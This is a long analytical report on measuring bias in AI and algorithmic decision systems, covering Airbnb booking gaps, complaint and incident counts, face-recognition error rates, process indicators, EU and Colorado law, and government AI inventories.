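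Airbnb, the holiday rental company, measures an outcome closer to what people want from it: the *booking success rate*, or the share of attempts to reserve a place that end in a confirmed booking. Hosts make many of the decisions to accept or reject guests, so a gap in this rate between racial groups can reflect discrimination by hosts as well as the design of the platform. Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) explains that the company estimates the race others would perceive from a guest's first name and profile photograph. Perceived race is arguably the right measure for discrimination by hosts, because they react to the name and face they see.

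Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* compares results for US guests in 2021 and 2023. The 2021 figures come from a random sample of 750,000 requests.

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Success rate, guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Failure rate, guests perceived as Black | 8.6% | 5.2% |
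| Failure rate, guests perceived as white | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Ratio of failure rates | 1.46 | 1.37 |

The gap nearly halved without making any group worse off, as success rates rose for every group. The relative gap in failure rates, shown in the last row, shrank less. In 2021, a Black guest's request was 46% more likely to fail than a white guest's, and two years later it was still 37% more likely. Much of the narrowing happened because failures became rarer for everyone. Black guests gained the most in absolute terms, with 34 more successful bookings per 1,000 attempts, compared with 21 for white guests.

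Airbnb credits several changes. It let more guests use Instant Book, which confirms a reservation without the host's approval. Some hosts had limited this feature to guests recommended by all their past hosts, and Airbnb broadened its definition of a good record. It also made pending requests more prominent, so that hosts left fewer unanswered. Finally, it helped guests collect reviews. Guests with reviews are more likely to book successfully, and Black and Latino guests had fewer reviews.

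An earlier measure was less effective. In 2018, Airbnb stopped showing hosts a guest's photograph until they had accepted the booking. The company reports in its six-year update that this reduced the gap only slightly. Hosts could presumably still see other signals of race, such as a name and a thin record of reviews. Having hosts make fewer decisions about individual guests may have narrowed the gap more.

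These figures cannot show how much each change contributed, because Airbnb made the changes at about the same time and reports no comparison group. The pandemic also made travel in 2021 unusual. The data come from Airbnb itself and omit people who gave up on the platform after earlier rejections. Confirmed bookings also do not measure how hosts treat guests on arrival. Still, Airbnb measured whether users got the bookings they were seeking and published the result for each group twice, and few of the metrics that developers publish come as close to people's experience.

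### Incidents, complaints and lawsuits

Counts of incidents, complaints and lawsuits are poor measures of how common harm is, or whether it is becoming rarer. However, they seem to avoid the problem of linking a metric to harm, because each case starts with someone who says a system hurt them or others. A single confirmed case can also disprove a claim that a safeguard always works.

The expected number of complaints about bias is roughly:

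**complaints = N × h × k × r**

Here N is the number of decisions, h is the share that wrongly harm someone, k is the share of the people harmed who know AI was involved, and r is the share of that group who complain. Suppose two hiring tools each wrongly reject 1% of applicants, and a tenth of the wrongly rejected applicants who know about the tool complain. The first tool assesses a million people, and 1% of those it wrongly rejects know about it, so it receives ten complaints. The second assesses 100,000 people, but its customers tell every applicant about the tool and half remember, so it receives 50 complaints. Judged by complaints, the second tool looks five times worse, although it has harmed a tenth as many people.

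A low count may therefore mean only that people are unaware of the system. New York's two complaints in two years about hiring tools are probably an example. The absence of reported wrongful arrests from British database searches may have the same explanation. Big Brother Watch, which Bot Mutiny quotes, says that police do not log their use of these searches, so people may become suspects without learning why. By contrast, Shaun Thompson, who is suing London's police, knew at once what had happened, because live cameras misidentified him and officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

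An error rate depends on what the errors are divided by. Police in Western Australia reported that a five-month trial of live face recognition scanned 1,380,882 faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one error for every 153,000 faces scanned. But if every correct alert led to an arrest, nine of 131 alerts were wrong, or about one in 15. Bot Mutiny reports that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate. The rate per face scanned matters to someone walking past the camera, while the rate per alert matters to an officer deciding whether to trust one. Neither rate shows whether the errors fell more heavily on one group.

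Incident databases also depend on what journalists cover. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has an entry on bias in British police searches that is based on a news story about the NPL's test. That entry covers a system that runs 25,000 searches a month, while another may describe a single mistake by a chatbot. More entries in a given year could mean more harm, more use of AI or more interest from reporters.

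In a lawsuit, unlike with the other counts, a court may force a company to hand over internal records. But people rarely sue without money, a lawyer and a law that covers their case. If US agencies stop bringing disparate-impact cases, the number of lawsuits may fall even if bias gets worse.

Organisations could make complaints more informative by telling people when AI has affected a decision, logging every use of the system, and publishing the number of decisions alongside the number of complaints. Those that did so would probably receive more complaints at first, and a regulator that treated the increase as evidence of worse bias would be punishing them for being open.

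### The six cases compared

| Case | Did the bias metric improve? | Did anyone measure what happened to people? | Did people's outcomes improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health-risk score | Yes, in the corrected algorithm | No: the published gain concerns who would qualify for care | Unknown |
| Commercial face analysis | Yes, at all three companies named in the first audit | No | Unknown |
| UK police face searches | Briefly, until police chiefs reversed the higher threshold | Partly: inspectors found some inappropriate action after matches | Unknown |
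| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Not enough: bias remained in the pilot after the city revised the model | Partly: the pilot showed how the model treated real applications | Unknown, and the city scrapped the model |
| Airbnb bookings | Yes: the Black–white gap fell from 2.7 to 1.4 points | Yes: confirmed bookings | Yes, for every group, though the cause is uncertain |
| Wisconsin risk scores | Little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions | Yes: bail decisions and defendants' later behaviour | Little overall change |

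## Records, impact assessments and interviews as signs of effort

People's outcomes clearly improved in only one of those six cases, and few organisations measure outcomes as directly as Airbnb did. Most can instead produce records of what they did about bias, such as tests, fixes and impact assessments. These process indicators are often the only evidence a buyer or regulator has before a system has affected anyone. But they do not guarantee a fair system. For example, Amsterdam's well-documented welfare model still showed bias in its pilot.

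### What to count

| Indicator | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Share of systems tested for bias before anyone uses them | A quick test counts as much as a thorough one |
| Monitoring after release | Share of systems in use that have had a bias check since their last major update | The check may use too few people to find a gap |
| Groups covered | Groups and combinations of groups tested, out of those the system affects | Some groups may be too small to test reliably |
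| Time to fix | Days from finding a gap to a new test that shows it has closed | Gaps that never close drop out of the average |
| Gaps left open | Known gaps that have a written reason and a review date | Anyone can write a reason |
| Consultation | Changes made because of what affected people said | Organisations may count meetings instead |
| Appeals upheld | Share of appeals that change the decision, by group | Most people never appeal |
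| Authority to stop a launch | Launches that a bias reviewer blocked, delayed or changed | Teams may drop bad systems before the review |

These counts should be divided by the company's total number of systems, not by the number of gaps it found. Suppose two companies each have 40 systems. The first tests ten, finds gaps in five and fixes them all. The second tests all 40, finds gaps in 20 and fixes 15. The first company has fixed 100% of the gaps it found and the second only 75%. But if half of the first company's 30 untested systems also have gaps, it has 15 systems with gaps it doesn't know about, while the second company has only five left to fix.

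Time to fix has a similar problem. A developer that fixed six gaps in 20 days each and has left four others open for 400 days can truthfully report an average repair time of 20 days. A better figure is the share of gaps fixed within 90 days, counting every gap found at least 90 days ago, which is 60% in this example.

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that people contest. If a lender rejects 10,000 applicants, 100 appeal and 30 succeed, the lender has corrected 30 mistakes. It could estimate how many it missed by having staff review a random sample of the other 9,900. If staff would overturn 5% of the sample, the estimate is that about 495 people were wrongly rejected and never appealed.

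A reviewer's authority to stop a launch means little if the reviewer never uses it. If one launch in 50 deserved to be stopped, a reviewer who caught every such launch would have less than a 2% chance of completing 200 reviews without stopping any. A company with such a record should be able to explain it, perhaps by showing that teams abandoned biased systems before review.

Averaging the indicators into one score can hide a serious failure. A company with full marks on seven of the eight indicators and zero for authority to stop a launch would score 88%, even though nobody there could keep a biased system off the market.

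### Voluntary frameworks and standards

Many of these indicators appear in NIST's *Measure*, part of a playbook for the US standards agency's voluntary framework on AI risk. It suggests that organisations track how often faults occur, how serious they are and how long repairs take. Organisations should also record which risks they will not measure and why, list the metrics they considered but did not use, and involve assessors who did not build the system. For bias, the suggested steps include:

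1. Identify the types of harm and the groups that might suffer them, including combinations of groups.
2. Measure the harm, using general fairness metrics where they fit and others developed with the communities affected.
3. Look for differences that matter in context, both between groups and within them.
4. Define how large a difference is acceptable and what to do if the system exceeds it.
5. Monitor the system's results against that limit.

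Each organisation sets its own limit, so one that accepts a gap of 30 percentage points could follow every step. The exercise is still useful if the organisation publishes the limit before testing, because outsiders can then criticise it and check whether the organisation stayed within it. NIST acknowledges that people can oversimplify or game metrics, and recommends checking regularly whether a metric is still useful. It is updating the framework and will then revise the playbook.

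International standards also cover some of these practices. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and outside bodies can certify organisations against it. Certification is evidence about the organisation's management, but it does not show that a particular model has a small gap between groups. ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes ways to treat unwanted bias in machine learning models that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. IEEE 7003 covers how to identify, address and document bias over a system's life.

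### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act turns some of these practices into legal duties, but the main duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes. Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

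Until then, the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to look for bias but does not require them to look for it. Existing laws against discrimination still apply.

Once the duties start, providers must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting harmful or illegal biases in their data. They must also keep technical documentation, which smaller companies may submit in simplified form. An inspector could use these records to count tests, gaps and fixes.

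Some deployers must also complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. The duty in Article 27 covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It leaves out most private employers. The assessment must identify the groups a system is likely to affect, the harms they might suffer and what the deployer will do if those harms occur.

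The 2026 amendment lets deployers refer to relevant parts of a data protection assessment they have already completed. The EU's AI Office must also produce a template questionnaire to simplify the task. Standard questions will make assessments easier to compare, but also easier to complete without much thought about the particular system. Regulators could check for this by comparing past assessments with monitoring results. If a deployer's assessments rarely include the gaps that monitoring later finds, the deployer is probably not assessing its systems very carefully.

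### Duties in Colorado

Colorado's new duties start on 1 January 2027, although a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a law firm's summary from May. Under the act, which the Colorado General Assembly passed that month, developers must tell deployers:

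- what the system is for, and which uses are known to be harmful or inappropriate
- what categories of data they used to train it, as far as they know
- its known limitations and risks
- how to use it, monitor it and have people review its output

Developers must also notify deployers of updates likely to change the system's results. Both must keep records for at least three years, and a deployer's records may include documents about changes it made to mitigate problems.

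A deployer that uses the system to help make an unfavourable decision about someone must explain the system's role to that person within 30 days. The person can then ask for meaningful human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, enough information to understand the output and the authority to overrule it. They must consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's answer. This definition is useful because an auditor can test it. If reviewers agree with the system in 999 of 1,000 appeals, the auditor should ask what evidence they looked at.

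None of these duties requires testing for bias, and the act drops the earlier law's annual impact assessments. The disclosure rule may discourage testing, because a developer has to disclose only the limitations it knows about, so one that never looks for gaps between groups has less to disclose. The act also excludes advertising and fraud prevention from the decisions it covers, so it would probably not apply to Meta's delivery of housing ads or to a fraud model like Amsterdam's.

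Only the attorney general can enforce the act's own requirements, and ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). This period is reasonable for a missing notice but less helpful to a rejected tenant, since someone else may have moved into the flat by then.

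### What practitioners report

Interviews can show what organisations actually do, which may differ from what the law requires. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 software practitioners with experience across 23 countries. Some initially confused fairness with accuracy, though participants went on to discuss data quality, model behaviour and accountability. Their teams cleaned, balanced and added to data to reduce bias, but did so inconsistently and often left gaps in the documentation. They frequently gave fairness lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features.

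These findings suggest that records can make a team's efforts to mitigate bias look worse or better than they are. A team that corrects its data without writing anything down will look careless to an auditor. Another may document that it balanced its data but never check whether the gap in decisions shrank.

Vague requirements make records even less informative. Boufaied and colleagues discuss an example from earlier research, a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. It has no metric or limit, and a lender has to consider applicants' finances, so a note that the system "met the requirement" would be meaningless. A checkable version might require the approval rate among reliable borrowers over 65 to be within five percentage points of the rate among younger ones, tested on at least 2,000 reliable borrowers in each age group.

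Twenty-six interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and the researchers did not measure the systems that participants built. But practitioners have little reason to invent stories about putting deadlines ahead of fairness, and the paper cites several earlier studies with similar findings. The lenders who described routinely searching for fairer models seem to have had more settled procedures, perhaps because they had been open to discrimination claims under US law for decades.

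### Responsibility across the supply chain

Even a careful team may control only part of a system. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and law on AI hiring. An employer may combine one company's software for reading résumés with another's ranking model and then choose its own cut-off score. Each company may believe it has complied with the law even though the combined system is biased.

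For example, suppose an employer uses three screening tools in a row, each from a different vendor. Each tool passes 50% of the group A applicants who reach it and 45% of those from group B. Every vendor can report an impact ratio of 0.9, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But 12.5% of group A gets through all three stages, compared with 9.1% of group B, so the overall ratio is 0.73, below the threshold.

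Sharma and Molamohammadi identify three ambiguities that make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Rules may not specify whether to measure bias at screening, interview or hiring. When a gap appears, nobody may know which component caused it. Vendors also update their software continually, while the rules tend to be written for annual audits of a system that stays the same.

They also argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. This seems too pessimistic about detecting a gap between groups, since an employer can compare who applied with who got an interview without understanding any of the software in between. Finding the cause is harder, but with the vendors' help the employer could rerun old applications, replacing one component at a time.

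General-purpose models make the problem worse, because their developers cannot foresee every use. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* therefore argues against requiring particular outcomes from such models, such as selection rates within 80% of each other. It recommends that providers disclose who they supply their models to and study how their design choices affect fairness, or at least give outside researchers enough information to do so. It also recommends that deployers disclose information about their users and any personalisation, and test for unfairness in the model, in the decisions it informs and in society more widely.

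| Party | What it controls | What it often cannot see | Evidence of effort to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Training and release | How customers use the model | Studies of how design choices affect gaps, and a list of the kinds of customers it supplies |
| Vendor of a hiring tool | The tool's design and customisation | Results at each employer | Test results for each version, and notices of updates |
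| Employer | Choice of vendor, settings and cut-off | How the vendor's model works | Selection rates from application to job offer, and a record of changes |
| Auditor | Its own tests | Training data and proprietary systems | A statement of what access it had and what it could not check |

The paper also questions whether a provider can ensure fairness by curating its training data, since researchers know little about how curation affects later uses. A provider may report that it removed biased text from the data, but a deployer would still need to test the model on its own task.

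The law is beginning to require companies to share information about AI systems with each other. Under the EU amendment, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give the system's provider. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failures and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. Colorado lets developers withhold trade secrets if they tell the deployer they have done so.

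### Public inventories as a test of disclosure

Outsiders cannot ask for records about a system they don't know exists, so some governments publish inventories of the AI they use. These inventories are a basic test of how well disclosure works.

New York City requires private employers to publish bias audits but has no complete inventory of its own agencies' AI tools. The state Comptroller reported the incomplete inventory in August 2026, in a follow-up to a 2023 audit, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies decide for themselves what to report, and risk assessments are at least partly voluntary. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partly carried out each of the 2023 audit's three recommendations and had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

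The city replied that its annual report in March documented a record number of tools. This could mean that agencies were reporting more of their AI or using more of it. City law also required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to evaluate tools and handle complaints. By late summer the city had budgeted for six posts but announced little else about the office.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes more detail. Under a 2025 White House policy, federal agencies must take precautions with "high-impact" AI, including testing it before use, assessing its effects, monitoring it and offering appeals. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

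FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the department's January inventory listed 51 high-impact uses. It also listed 46 uses that the policy presumed were high-impact but DHS decided were not, usually because the AI only supported a human decision. Excluding such uses can greatly raise a compliance rate. For example, if 45 of the 51 uses had met every requirement, DHS could have reported 88% compliance. If the other 46 had also counted and had no safeguards, the rate would have been 46%.

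In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that human review does not justify these exemptions because people cannot judge independently once they have seen an AI's output. This claim is too broad, since seeing risk scores barely changed bail decisions in the Wisconsin trial. But Froude's main example is persuasive. Border surveillance towers alert agents when they detect a person. Agents can ignore an alert, but they cannot watch the whole border themselves, so they have no chance to review what the towers do not flag.

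The inventory showed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using a face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, since May 2025 without finishing the app's impact assessment or setting up an appeals process. It also showed that ICE had begun using a language model to score job applicants' résumés before it finished testing the model.

When DHS updated the inventory in July, months after the deadline, it filled in most of the missing information about safeguards. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes how some entries became less informative. DHS downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. It also moved a licence plate tool from deployed to pilot status and removed the same kind of information, although the tool had been operational since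 September 2025. ICE had retired the résumé tool by then.

A complete form may still contain little evidence. The congressional watchdog GAO found in 2024 that one of two cybersecurity systems in the DHS inventory was not AI. In February 2026 it found that the latest inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The updated entry for Mobile Fortify includes a statement that ICE has "sufficient monitoring protocols" but no results. EconoTimes also reports that the 2025 policy dropped an explicit requirement to check whether systems perform worse for some demographic groups. An agency might therefore complete its paperwork without calculating any difference in performance between groups.

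Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal standards for transparency. Much of their criticism is compatible with GAO's finding, which concerned whether the required information was present. They also object that the public cannot use that information to assess a system's risks.

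### Effort and paperwork

Supporters of process evidence can point out that outcome data are often unavailable, because a model is new, an employer has too few applicants to measure a gap, or nobody recorded applicants' race. Records are then the main way to tell whether an organisation was careful or lucky. Gathering information can also change behaviour. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* describes a handful of cases in which companies or police forces changed or suspended systems after audits exposed bias, but acknowledges that transparency does not guarantee accountability.

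Critics reply that organisations learn to produce whatever evidence they are rewarded for. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to civil rights laws that left the meaning of compliance unclear. Employers created anti-discrimination policies, offices and complaint procedures, and courts came to treat these as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Researchers call this *symbolic compliance*. An AI impact assessment that nobody uses to change the system would be another example.

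Both sides have a point, because some records are much harder to fake than others. Suppose half of all companies are careful about bias, and 95% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones complete an impact assessment. A completed assessment then raises the chance that a company is careful only from 50% to 54%, while a missing one lowers it to 20%. If 40% of careful companies and 4% of careless ones have delayed a profitable launch because of bias, evidence of such a delay raises the chance from 50% to 91%.

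These percentages are invented, but they suggest that a regulator should investigate when paperwork is missing and shouldn't stop investigating just because it is complete. The most informative records are of decisions that went against the organisation's immediate interests, such as delaying a launch, choosing a less profitable model or publishing a bad result.

The studies of practice do not show whether better processes lead to smaller gaps or less harm. Boufaied and colleagues asked people about their work, and Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed literature and law. Neither study scored organisations' processes and compared the scores with what happened to people. Some companies improved after a public audit, which is encouraging, but this is evidence for publishing bad results, not for private assessments.

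Comparing organisations that test more with those that test less could make testing appear to cause bias, because those with the worst known problems may do the most testing. A better study would follow organisations before and after a new duty begins, alongside similar ones that the duty does not cover. Researchers could do this when Colorado's new duties begin in January 2027, by comparing employers there with employers in neighbouring states. They would need each group's selection rates from before and after the change, which the act does not require employers to publish.
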